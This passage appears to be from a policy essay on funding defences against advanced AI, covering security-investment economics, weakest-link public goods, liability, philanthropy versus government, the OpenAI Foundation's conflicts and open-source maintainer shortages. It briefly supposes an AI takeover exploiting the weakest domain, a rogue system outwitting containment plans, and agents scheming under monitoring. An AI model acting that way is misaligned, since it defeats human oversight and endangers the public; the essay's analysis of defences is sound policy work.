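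An earlier grant from the fund better illustrates what Founders Pledge means by resilience. It paid $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan American think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to threats from advanced AI. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* lists subjects including whistleblower protections, a possible safety review board and adapting existing crisis plans to AI incidents. The grant didn't buy any defences directly, but Founders Pledge hoped the research would lead the US government to prepare better and other governments to follow.

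The grant helped pay for *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025). They call AI risk "a public problem in private hands" because the government has the duty to protect national security while AI companies have the technical knowledge. They argue that companies lack the incentive to manage dangers that extend far beyond their own business, and that their voluntary promises will become more expensive to keep as models improve. They think waiting for full evidence would be a mistake because effective defences take time to develop. They recommend more money for the federal centre that tests AI models, contingency plans for AI emergencies, and regular exercises for officials and companies to rehearse their response.

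They also recommended a plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. Seven months later, in June 2026, President Trump ordered the government to evaluate frontier models for cyber capabilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports the order without crediting the CNAS grant. It argues that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond "whatever the politics". If so, some of what the grant was meant to achieve would have happened anyway, and the grant's contribution would be to make the response earlier or better.

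### Losses that fall on other people

The bank in the earlier example bore the whole cost of a break-in, but the owner of a system often bears only part of it. When a company loses its customers' records, the customers face the identity theft. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, a guest essay by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, gives the example of the credit agency Equifax. In 2017, anyone on the internet could log in to one of its sensitive applications with "admin" as both the username and the password. Another breach at the company exposed records on more than 160 million people.

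A model by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. In one version, a firm that spends z dollars on extra security reduces the chance that an attack succeeds to

S(z) = v/(αz + 1)^β

Here v is the chance of success with no extra spending, and α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. Let v be 0.5, α be 1/100,000 and β be 1, and suppose that an attack is certain to come. The chance of a breach is then 0.5/(1 + z/100,000), and a firm that would lose L dollars in a breach has a total expected cost of

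C(z) = 0.5L/(1 + z/100,000) + z

Like the bank, the firm should stop when another dollar no longer pays for itself. Setting the derivative of C(z) to zero gives

0.5L ÷ [100,000 × (1 + z/100,000)²] = 1

(1 + z/100,000)² = L/200,000

z = 100,000 × (√(L/200,000) − 1)

If the firm would lose $1 million, the square root is √5, or about 2.236. The firm spends about $124,000, which leaves a breach risk of 0.5/2.236, or 22 per cent. If the breach would also cost customers and neighbours $19 million, society's loss would be $20 million. The square root is then √100, or 10, so the best spending is $900,000 and the risk falls to 5 per cent.

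| Loss that the spender takes into account | Best spending | Remaining risk of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 or less | $0 | 50% |
| $1 million | $124,000 | 22% |
| $2 million | $216,000 | 16% |
| $10 million | $607,000 | 7% |
| $20 million | $900,000 | 5% |

The firm minimizes its own expected cost by stopping at $124,000, where another dollar of spending would save it $1 and save everyone together $20. Raising its budget to $900,000 would take another $776,000 and prevent about $3.5 million of expected losses, but almost all of that benefit would go to others. The firm's own expected cost, including the spending, would rise from about $347,000 to $950,000.

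The top row is the most worrying for essential services. On these numbers, a small water utility that would lose no more than $200,000 of its own money does best to spend nothing extra and accept an even chance of a breach, however much a breach would harm the town it supplies. Gordon and Loeb analyse a second formula, in which very vulnerable systems cost so much to protect that owners do best to spend nothing on protecting them. In their example, with $400,000 at stake, a firm spends nothing if an attack's chance of success is above about 70 per cent, or below about 10 per cent, where the system is already fairly safe.

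Gordon and Loeb prove that, for both formulas, a firm should never spend more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss. Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the business school where they developed the model, still presents this as a benchmark for executives. The firm in the example spends about 25 per cent of its own expected loss, which is within the benchmark but only about 1 per cent of society's expected loss.

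These figures should not be applied to an AI takeover. Gordon and Loeb say that their model isn't meant for public assets or catastrophic losses, since it assumes that a small chance of ruin is no worse than a certain loss of the same expected size. The example also depends on an invented assumption that society's loss is 20 times the firm's. If it were only twice the firm's, the firm's $124,000 would be only $92,000 below the ideal.

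### When the weakest member sets the level

Many systems depend on several organisations at once. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian compares them to a city that relies on a wall. The city's safety may depend on the builders' total effort, the height of the wall at its lowest point or, if there are several walls, the height of the tallest one. Protection is a public good in all three cases, but Jack Hirshleifer, whose work Varian builds on, showed in 1983 that people contribute differently in each.

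When a city's safety depends on total effort, or only on its tallest wall, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does the work and everyone else free-rides. When it depends on the lowest point in the wall, the person with the least to gain relative to their costs determines how safe everyone is, since nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch. Adding people with varied costs therefore makes a city safer if it relies on total effort, because one of them may build cheaply, but less safe if it relies on its lowest point, because one of them may find building very expensive.

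Suppose two utilities share a network, and the smaller of their security budgets determines the risk for both, by the same formula as before. One would lose $1 million in a breach and the other $20 million. The first spends $124,000. The second would be willing to spend $900,000, but spending more than $124,000 would not reduce the risk, so it also spends $124,000 and both face a 22 per cent risk. If the second utility spent ten times as much anyway, recorded security spending would rise sharply, but neither utility would be safer.

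Their combined loss is $21 million, and each extra step of protection now costs two dollars, one at each utility. The best level therefore satisfies

(1 + z/100,000)² = 52.5

which gives about $625,000 each and a risk of 7 per cent. If a donor gave the smaller utility $500,000 on top of what it already spends, the larger one would find it worthwhile to match the increase. The gift would add about $1 million to security, so c in the crowding-out formula would be −1.

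The larger utility could make this payment itself, and probably would if there were only two utilities. Among thousands of organisations, each has reason to wait for another to pay. Varian also shows that the problem comes from differences between members. If all members have the same costs and benefits, the best outcome they can reach by acting separately is also the best for the group. The weakest-link argument is therefore strong for a power grid that joins national companies to small-town utilities, and weaker for a group of similar large banks.

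otto.barten and Martin describe an AI system that needs to win in only one domain, so defenses against it would be only as strong as the weakest domain. Almost all the spending in Gartner's worldwide total could go to cybersecurity without strengthening that domain.

### Budgets set by earlier attacks

Companies learn how much attacks cost from the ones they suffer. In Gordon and Loeb's model, L is the damage from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. A firm that would lose $10 million in a breach and expects an attack one year in ten therefore sets L at $1 million and spends $124,000. If AI makes attacks five times as likely, the firm should spend $400,000, but it won't discover this for several years if it relies on its own records. Maryland Smith Research points out that firms can keep updating their estimates. This helps when attacks are frequent enough for firms to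 count them, but no firm has a record of attempted AI takeovers to update from.

Stronger attackers can also make each dollar of protection less effective. If α halves in the example, the firm's best budget falls slightly, to $116,000, while society's rises from $900,000 to about $1.2 million. The firm's risk rises from 22 to 32 per cent. A sensible owner could therefore keep its budget steady, or even cut it, as its systems became much easier to break into.

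Newman thinks the low number of serious attacks on infrastructure already gives a false impression of how secure it is. He describes a "cyberattack overhang", in which power, water and transport systems keep running mainly because the states able to attack them have held back. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that gained footholds in the networks of American infrastructure, including ports and the controls for energy and water, to prepare for possible disruption. Newman expected AI to give similar abilities to groups with less to fear from retaliation, a prediction that Claude Mythos has since made more plausible.

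Varian's model of attackers and defenders suggests that this change could be sudden. In the model, the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit wins. Suppose a unit of effort costs each side $1, the defender is protecting something worth $100 to it, and the attacker would gain $20. The attacker gives up, and the defender spends just enough to deter it. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to 10 cents, the attacker has the lower ratio, and the defender has to make as much effort as it can while the attacker keeps trying. If AI cuts both sides' costs tenfold, the defender keeps its advantage. Newman thinks progress might favour defenders in principle, because an ideally built system would have no flaws to find. But he doubts defenders will use the tools in time, because so many important systems still run out-of-date software.

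Companies have some incentive to prepare for AI accidents without being pushed, but less to prepare for a national catastrophe. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience is in the interest of firms and countries because those that can absorb AI accidents will keep more of the benefits of AI than their rivals. Companies that repeatedly lose money to faulty AI agents will presumably buy better ways to detect and stop them, and some of those would also help against a hostile system. Jackson is mostly writing about frequent accidents that cost millions to billions of dollars and fall well short of a national catastrophe. A company can recover its spending on that kind of resilience within a few years, but not its spending on a plan for an event that would probably end its business along with everyone else's.

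### Laws, public money and gifts

Economists usually answer externalities with laws or taxes. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a 2015 report from the University of Maryland, includes one article on externalities in the Gordon-Loeb model and another on what governments can do about private underinvestment. A rule can reach every firm in a sector, while a donor who paid the missing $776,000 per firm would spend $100 million on fewer than 130 firms. The donor would also need to require each firm to maintain its own spending, so that the donation didn't replace it.

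Liability can work even if courts enforce it imperfectly. If the firm in the example had to bear half of the $20 million loss, it would spend $607,000 and cut its risk to 7 per cent, close to the ideal. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used court cases to estimate the size of such outside losses and the share that the law already makes firms pay. Where courts already make firms pay much of the loss, the gap for a donor to fill is smaller than the total outside loss suggests.

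The best liability rule depends on how the defences combine. When security depends on everyone's total effort, Varian finds that the member who can reduce the risk most cheaply should pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. When it depends on the weakest member, it doesn't work in general to make that member compensate the others regardless of its conduct, because people who expect full compensation have less reason to take care. A negligence rule works better, with a court setting a standard of care and only those who fall below it having to pay. Security regulations that set a minimum standard work similarly.

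Liability and regulation both have limits that matter for AI. A firm with $2 million in assets can't lose more than that, however large the claim against it, so it would spend about $216,000 on security and keep a 16 per cent risk. Open-source volunteers who became liable for their code would be more likely to quit than to spend money on securing it. After a successful takeover, there might be no court to hear a claim. Regulation has a different limit, since a small utility may be unable to afford the standard a regulator sets.

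Public money suits the utility better than a gift, since its state or its customers can pay every year and a donor probably won't. A gift makes more sense for volunteers whose software is used around the world, because no single government has much reason to pay for all of them. A gift can also help when a regulator has legal powers before it has the staff to use them. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge directed $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, both research groups, for tests of how readily AI models manipulate people. The European Union's AI Office would need these tests before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. The tests belong to prevention, but an agency that had to write a plan for containing a rogue AI system could face the same staff shortage. Such a gift has to arrive early, since the government may well pay for the work once it has hired people.

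A donor can also pay for work that an agency can't easily commission for itself, such as a campaign to preserve the agency, which would rightly attract suspicion if the agency funded it. For example, Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work defending the UK's position on AI safety, including its AI Security Institute.

Research on what the rules should require has the largest potential return, but the estimate of that return is the least reliable. If a new standard raised security spending to $900,000 at each of 1,000 firms like the one in the example, society would gain about $2.7 billion after paying for the extra security. A grant of $156,770 would then pay for itself if it raised the chance of that standard by 0.006 percentage points. Nobody could detect a change that small, and the same reasoning would justify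 almost any grant to a think tank. A donor needs more specific evidence, such as an official's request for the analysis or a bill that lacks a workable standard.

A donation for everyday security at a small utility is easiest to defend as a stopgap while a legislature debates who should pay. The donor has to say at the start when the money will end, because a utility that expects another donation has less reason to ask its customers or its state for help.

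## The case for dividing the work between governments and donors

A donor who pays for a small utility's security as a stopgap is counting on someone else to take over the cost. Supporters of a division of labour would make that the general rule, with donors starting projects, testing them and arguing for the ones that work, while governments pay to run them at full size and pass laws that require people to take part. On this view, a foundation with a budget far smaller than the state's can do a lot of good by finding out what the state should buy.

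### What each kind of funder can do

| | Governments | Companies | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Can fund a national programme every year from taxes | Large where customers or their own losses justify it | Usually small, and for a fixed term |
| Legal authority | Can order, inspect and punish | Can set terms for suppliers and users | None |
| Secret intelligence | Spy agencies' reports on attackers | Records from their own products and networks | Only what others share |
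| Speed | Slow in ordinary times, fast in some emergencies | Fast on their own products | Fast if staff are in place |
| Tolerance of failure | Low in most ministries, high in a few research agencies | High if the possible profit is high | High, since no voter or customer can withdraw the money |
| Reach across borders | Through treaties and aid | Wherever they do business | Wherever local law admits foreign gifts |
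| Freedom to criticise | Officials rarely criticise their own ministers | Little, about themselves or large customers | Wide, except about the source of the money |

Legal authority is the clearest difference. A defence that fails when one operator refuses to join needs a state behind it.

Secret intelligence helps defenders prepare for the attacks that are coming. Microsoft and several Western intelligence agencies exposed Volt Typhoon, the Chinese operation inside American infrastructure, on the same day in May 2023. A foundation would have learned of it only when it became public. Donors are therefore better placed to fund defences that work against many kinds of attack than ones aimed at a particular group of hackers.

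Donors are not always quick. In April 2020, Fast Grants, a private fund for Covid-19 research, promised scientists an answer within 48 hours. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience in October 2025. Seven months later, it was still finalising its first resilience grants and hiring the people to run the programme.

Private donors can sometimes fund international work that would arouse suspicion if a government paid for it. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* describes a grant from the company OpenAI to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, for an international system to share warnings of biological threats from AI. Foreign laboratories might hesitate to report to such a system if an American agency ran it. But the grants are small. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners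 with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026), the company split $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits among 14 projects, each lasting six months. That averages about $71,000 in cash per project, which might pay for designing an international system but is unlikely to pay for building one.

The freedom to criticise matters most when a finding might embarrass someone powerful. The Hewlett Foundation, whose money comes from an older technology fortune, gave University of Virginia researchers $3.4 million to examine how well AI models' test scores reflect what the models can do in a real biology laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. A poor test could lead people to underestimate or overestimate the risk. AI companies have a stake in the answer, as does any agency that has already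 based a policy on the scores.

### Foundations as experimenters

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, gives the best-known defence of this role in *Just Giving* (2018), which is about foundations in general. He starts out suspicious of them because they let rich people direct tax-subsidised money to public purposes, potentially for ever, without answering to voters or customers.

Reich's defence relies on that same insulation. Companies have to show investors a return, and politicians have to show voters results before the next election, so both avoid experiments that take decades and often fail. A foundation can run those experiments, and if one succeeds, Reich wants the public to decide, through its government, whether to adopt the result. On his account, a foundation that funds only safe, short projects gives up its best justification for being unaccountable.

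A pilot can be worth far more than it costs. Suppose a national programme would cost $1 billion and bring $3 billion of benefits if it worked, but has only a one in five chance of working. A government that launched it at once would expect $600 million of benefits for its billion, so it sensibly refuses. If a $20 million pilot could reveal whether the programme works, the government would spend the billion only after a success. The expected gain is

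p × q × (B − C) − T

where p is the chance that the idea works, q the chance that the government adopts a success, B the benefit, C the cost of the full programme and T the cost of the pilot. With certain adoption (q = 1), this comes to 0.2 × $2 billion − $20 million, or $380 million. The pilot breaks even if the government would adopt a success just 5 per cent of the time.

That threshold is low only because the assumed benefits are so large. If the programme brought $1.2 billion in benefits instead of $3 billion, the chance of adoption would have to be 50 per cent for the pilot to break even. The calculation also assumes that the government's billion would otherwise do a billion dollars of good, and that the government would never have run the pilot itself. Studies of crowding out are relevant to the second assumption.

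Andrew Carnegie paid for public library buildings, but normally only in towns that promised to spend a tenth of the gift every year on running them. A donor to a water utility could ask the utility's state for the same kind of promise.

Pilots are less useful for some kinds of hardening. Engineers can measure how long a laboratory takes to detect a new virus, but nobody can test a containment plan on a real AI takeover. Drills will reveal a missing telephone number or an official without the power to act, but not whether the plan works against a system smarter than the people who wrote the plan.

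### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation is the richest donor to take up hardening. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, left the company's research side in March 2026 to lead its resilience work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, dates Zaremba's essay on the programme to 1 June.

Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories, a national electrical code and public investment in places the market had neglected. The comparison mostly fits a division of labour between governments and donors, though insurers first paid for Underwriters Laboratories to limit their own losses.

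The programme begins with four areas: biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Cyber defence was added after March, when Bret Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* listed only the other three as first priorities. Between the two announcements, Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do to software, which may have contributed to the change.

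Zaremba accepts much of the argument that existing budgets leave donors little to add in cyber defence. He writes that many large companies can spend heavily to secure their own systems, but he expects to put significant resources into important organisations that have less money and would adopt new defences too slowly. He also wants to prepare for security problems that only much more advanced AI will bring. He therefore judges which parts of cybersecurity are neglected by who owns the system and how new the threat is. He reasons similarly about model safety, so his argument does not favour alignment over hardening, or the reverse. In his view, AI companies already invest a lot in model safety, but society also needs independent testers and public research.

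The Straits Times reported that in September OpenAI's Daybreak scheme offered subsidised tools to the same small organisations. The Foundation's cyber grants will therefore probably add more if they pay for engineers' time or new equipment than if they pay for similar tools.

Zaremba's team was finalising more than $130 million in grants in June and promised details soon. The clearest disclosure since then has come from a recipient, the nonprofit SecureBio. Its *building a three day early warning* announces $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation for a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of checking for known germs, so it can detect a virus engineered to match none of them. SecureBio doesn't say whether the grant is part of the $130 million, but if it is, it accounts for about 13 per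 cent.

SecureBio plans to use the money to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a result from fourteen days to three within a year. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, raising the alarm eleven days sooner would mean about one-thirteenth as many infections at that point. SecureBio will also collect nasal swabs in three more cities and hire outsiders to look for ways an attacker could evade the system.

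This is close to what Reich has in mind. SecureBio wants to prove that fast detection is possible and to show governments and other donors more clearly what a full system would cost, though it says protecting a whole country would take far more money. But most of the gain in speed will come from transport, automation and data handling, not new research, and the laboratory has been running well below capacity because supplies are expensive. Those are ordinary running costs, which a health ministry could have covered already. SecureBio names Coefficient Giving among its earlier supporters, so one philanthropy has in effect followed another, and no government has taken over the funding yet.

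The Foundation has published more about its health grants. In *Public Data for Health*, published in September, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described some of the projects by name. They justified the gifts by arguing that no single institution has enough reason or capacity to pay for data that everyone can use, which is equally true of an outbreak alarm.

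By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the New York Times. The total covers every programme, so it doesn't measure spending on hardening. It is still far more than the roughly $7.6 million the nonprofit gave away in 2024, according to Observer.

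### Who paid first, and who paid later

Let's Encrypt is the best case for philanthropic money in computer security. A website needs a digital certificate before browsers can make an encrypted connection to it, and in the early 2010s most site owners had to pay for one and install it by hand. Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights charity) and researchers at the University of Michigan founded a nonprofit to issue certificates free and automatically, with early sponsorship from Cisco and Akamai. The service opened to the public in December 2015.

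The nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt reported in February 2020 that it was serving nearly 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and about $3.35 million a year, or less than two cents per site. The share of web pages that browsers loaded over an encrypted connection had risen from 58 per cent in June 2017 to 81 per cent. Let's Encrypt was responsible for only part of this increase. Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, had begun encrypting its customers' sites for free in 2014, and from 2018 Google's Chrome labelled unencrypted sites "not secure".

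Companies took over most of the support for Let's Encrypt. Technology firms sponsor much of its running cost, and a browser maker put pressure on websites that had not yet adopted encryption. The American government required encryption on its own federal sites but never had to take over the service. Let's Encrypt stayed cheap because software could do nearly all the work. A donor can't expect replacing pumps or staffing a hospital's security desk to be as cheap.

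Hewlett paid for people and ideas instead. Its Cyber Initiative began in 2014 with $20 million, added $45 million that year for new centres at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and grew into a ten-year programme of about $130 million. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) claims that its own initiative established cyber policy as a field. This is hard to test, because governments and companies would have hired cyber experts anyway as attacks got worse.

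The link between early work and later funding is easier to trace in one case. The Berkeley centre helped to found a consortium of university clinics where students give small organisations free security help. The later money again came from a company's charity rather than a government, when Google's charitable arm pledged more than $20 million to such clinics in 2023.

In July 2026 Hewlett returned with $100 million over five years for security and new technologies, including defending power grids, water systems and hospitals against attacks that use AI. That is about $20 million a year, compared with roughly $13 million under the old initiative. Hewlett probably returned both because AI created new problems and because too few others had taken over the old ones.

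Vaccines needed far more money. An Ebola vaccine that had protected monkeys sat undeveloped for years because it had no profitable market, and the 2014 epidemic in West Africa showed how harmful the delay had been. In January 2017 the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, joined several governments in launching the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines against diseases that might cause epidemics. It started with $460 million, including $100 million pledged by each of the two charities and more than half from governments.

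CEPI agreed to fund three Covid-19 vaccines in January 2020, less than two weeks after scientists in China published the virus's genome. The University of Queensland abandoned one of them that December because it caused false positives on HIV tests, but CEPI could tolerate that failure because it had funded several vaccines. CEPI also paid to make doses of Moderna's vaccine, another of the three, for its first trial. The US government later committed about $2.5 billion to develop and buy Moderna's vaccine.

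The American government took the early risk on Moderna's vaccine. In 2013 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the American military, offered the company up to $25 million for work on the same technology. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health also helped to design the vaccine. The coalition filled a gap of a few weeks when speed mattered most, so the case is a textbook handover only if the story starts in 2020.

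DARPA also acted first on automated software repair. In August 2023 it announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that automatically find and fix flaws in open-source programs. The prizes totalled $29.5 million, including money from a sister agency for health research. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, or 86 per cent, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, and the finalists agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use.

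AI companies supplied models and credits for the contest, and in 2026 they put far more money into the same kind of work through Glasswing and Daybreak. In this case, a government agency did the job that the division of labour gives to donors, and companies scaled it up. Overloaded maintainers were still a problem that donors could help with.

### When nobody takes over

All four projects secured later funding, but CEPI got much less than it asked for. It sought $3.5 billion for its second five-year plan, and a summit in London in March 2022 raised about $1.5 billion, even though governments had just lived through the worst pandemic in a century. COVAX, the scheme CEPI helped run for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. This was partly because rich countries had bought up the early supply and India, a major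 producer, had restricted exports.

Governments also abandon programmes they have funded for years. In September 2025 the US federal government stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which turned to charging membership fees to the public bodies it serves. The towns least able to pay often have the weakest security. Government adoption therefore doesn't guarantee a service's funding, and a donor who paid for it at first may have to do so again.

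The organisation between a donor and its grantees can also shut down. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded. The fund survived, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, now manages it. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on detecting disguised biological threats and on monitoring AI agents for signs of scheming.

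Governments are least likely to take over the funding of independent criticism. A government might buy a working outbreak alarm, but it has little reason to fund think tanks that criticize its plans, and they would lose much of their value if it did. A donor who starts such a group should expect to support it for as long as it is needed. The same goes for campaigns like the one Founders Pledge supported to defend Britain's policy on AI safety. Such support can end. The MacArthur Foundation was one of the largest private funders of research on nuclear weapons policy until it announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field.

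### Donors whom nobody elected

One weakness of Reich's defence is that a foundation's trustees choose which experiments to run, so they have already limited the public's options by the time it votes. They may also have funded the experts whom the government consults. If the trustees choose badly, a security programme can do harm, for example by publishing a method for finding software flaws before anyone can fix those flaws.

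The usual reply, that the experiments are small and a legislature still has to approve anything bigger, is harder to accept now that donors are larger. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) puts the philanthropic promises of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk at almost $300 billion, more than three times the Gates Foundation's assets, and warns that such sums could give AI companies influence well beyond their business.

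The OpenAI Foundation's share alone was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their assets each year. The rule doesn't bind the OpenAI Foundation, which doesn't count as private, but 5 per cent of its share would be about $8.4 billion. The federal agency that leads on civilian cyber defence has had a budget of about $3 billion in recent years. A donor as large as the foundation could run a national programme itself, leaving the public no separate decision about whether to adopt it.

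Openness would help, but there has been little so far. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that AI companies have not decided how transparent their giving will be or who will choose the beneficiaries. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's plan to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. He also warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons, who assumed that being good at business would make them good at philanthropy.

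Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political gifts by its fund. That removes one danger, but it also means the fund can't do part of the donors' job, which is to argue for the laws that only governments can pass. The OpenAI Foundation describes its resilience programme as support for "practical technical solutions", which suggests that it doesn't see itself mainly as an advocate either. If the richest donors don't fund campaigns for legislation, smaller donors without AI shares will have to.

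### Wealth that depends on OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. It ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, so the value of almost everything it owns depends on the company whose risks it proposes to reduce. A 10 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost it nearly $17 billion, about 17 times the $1 billion minimum it planned for its first year of larger grants.

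Suppose the Foundation gives $20 million to a research group, the group's findings lead a regulator to delay a product, and the delay takes 1 per cent off the company's value. The Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than 80 times the grant. Its trustees could, and perhaps would, still approve the grant in good conscience, but they would know how much the Foundation stood to lose. Taylor also chairs the company's board.

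The conflict of interest could affect which problems seem worth funding as well as which groups get the money. Zaremba told Heath that "there is no way to align fire" and that people need to be resilient to the outcomes. Heath took this to mean that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable. A foundation whose wealth depends on AI's growth would prefer helping society cope with AI to paying people who want to slow it down. That bias would favour hardening, so a large OpenAI budget for resilience is weak evidence that resilience is the best use of the money.

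A contract can only partly deal with this, as SecureBio's grant shows. SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. It agreed with the Foundation that the grant would pay only for pathogen detection and would not limit what any part of SecureBio researches or publishes. The testing team has its own leaders and budget. These are good terms, but the grant covers only a year of work, and a contract can't stop an organisation from hoping for a renewal.

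Defenders of the Foundation can point out that an AI disaster could wipe out the value of its stake in OpenAI, so a prudent owner would pay to prevent one. The Foundation also controls the company, and an order from its board to delay a dangerous model might do more than any grant. Both points are fair, but they are weaker for harms that fall on other people while OpenAI stays profitable than for disasters that would ruin the company.

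Selling shares would reduce the OpenAI Foundation's financial tie to OpenAI, though it might also weaken the Foundation's control over the company. A simpler safeguard is for other donors to pay for the work most likely to hurt OpenAI's business, such as independent tests of its models and research on liability. The Foundation can pay for detecting viruses in wastewater with little reason for suspicion, because that work threatens nobody's revenue.

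## Gaps in software, essential services and AI developers' security

By late 2026, AI companies were spending heavily on tools that find software flaws. Much less money was going to the people who fix those flaws, to the small utilities and hospitals that have to install the fixes, or to protecting model weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services.

### Open-source software

OpenSSL is a free code library that encrypts much of the traffic between browsers and websites. In April 2014 researchers revealed a flaw in it, soon named Heartbleed, that let an attacker read a server's memory in pieces of up to 64 kilobytes and look for passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL's foundation had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time each year, for more than half a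 million lines of code.

The foundation had more income than the $2,000 that people often quote as its whole budget. ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014) reports that it also sold support contracts and consulting, though it never took in more than $1 million a year. ACM Queue describes it as essentially a consultancy that tested software against a government standard. That income paid for what customers wanted, and hardly anyone was paying for a careful search through old code. Later in April 2014, after the damage became public, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit backed by large technology companies, set up a fund for critical projects and agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

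PHP, the programming language behind just under 70 per cent of the websites whose server-side language is known, had a similar scare in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports that researchers at two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had used AI models in August to help find flaws that let an intruder run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation released its fix a day early, on 21 October, after Calif accidentally published a video of the attack. European governments took websites offline, and America's National Security Agency told organisations to update immediately or disconnect their servers.

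The foundation that coordinated this repair has one full-time employee, its director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. Barron said the project was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, without twice as many contributors. She also said the foundation had no evidence that hackers had exploited the flaws before they became public, so the thin staffing doesn't seem to have led to a disaster this time. The most expensive company membership The PHP Foundation advertises costs $100,000 a year.

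The AI companies have given some money for maintainers as well as for scanning. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI for two of its security programmes. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes the aim as moving beyond finding flaws to deploying fixes. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, this would pay for about 62 engineers for one year.

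Governments contribute a little. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which puts public money into open-source infrastructure, has supported OpenSSL. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs, but said it would use existing federal resources, which suggests little new money. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* counts at least five industry coalitions formed between May and July to help with repairs. It is too early to say how much engineering time they will supply.

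OpenSSL has more money than it did in 2014, but also far more work. In 2025 its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month. That has since risen to 70, according to the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of a little over 400 reports in twelve months, 43 led to a published vulnerability. Engineers also had to investigate and answer the rest, and it can take longer to show that a suspected flaw is harmless than to confirm a real one.

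A simple example shows how a flood of reports can reduce the number of repairs. Suppose a project has three engineers who work 480 hours a month between them. They need 8 hours to check a report and 24 more to repair a real flaw, and one report in ten is real. If they check everything before repairing anything, the number of flaws they fix in a month is the smaller of

n/10 and (480 − 8n)/24

where n is the number of reports. The first quantity is how many real flaws there are to fix, and the second is how many repairs the engineers have time for after checking.

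| Reports a month | Real flaws among them | Flaws fixed by three engineers | Flaws fixed by four engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 60 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Better detection leads to more repairs until reports reach about 46 a month. Beyond that, checking each extra report takes time away from repairs, and at 60 reports the three engineers spend all their time checking. A real team would leave some reports unread, including some that describe real flaws. At 60 reports, a fourth engineer at $200,000 a year would add six repairs a month, at about $2,800 each, while another free AI scanner would add none.

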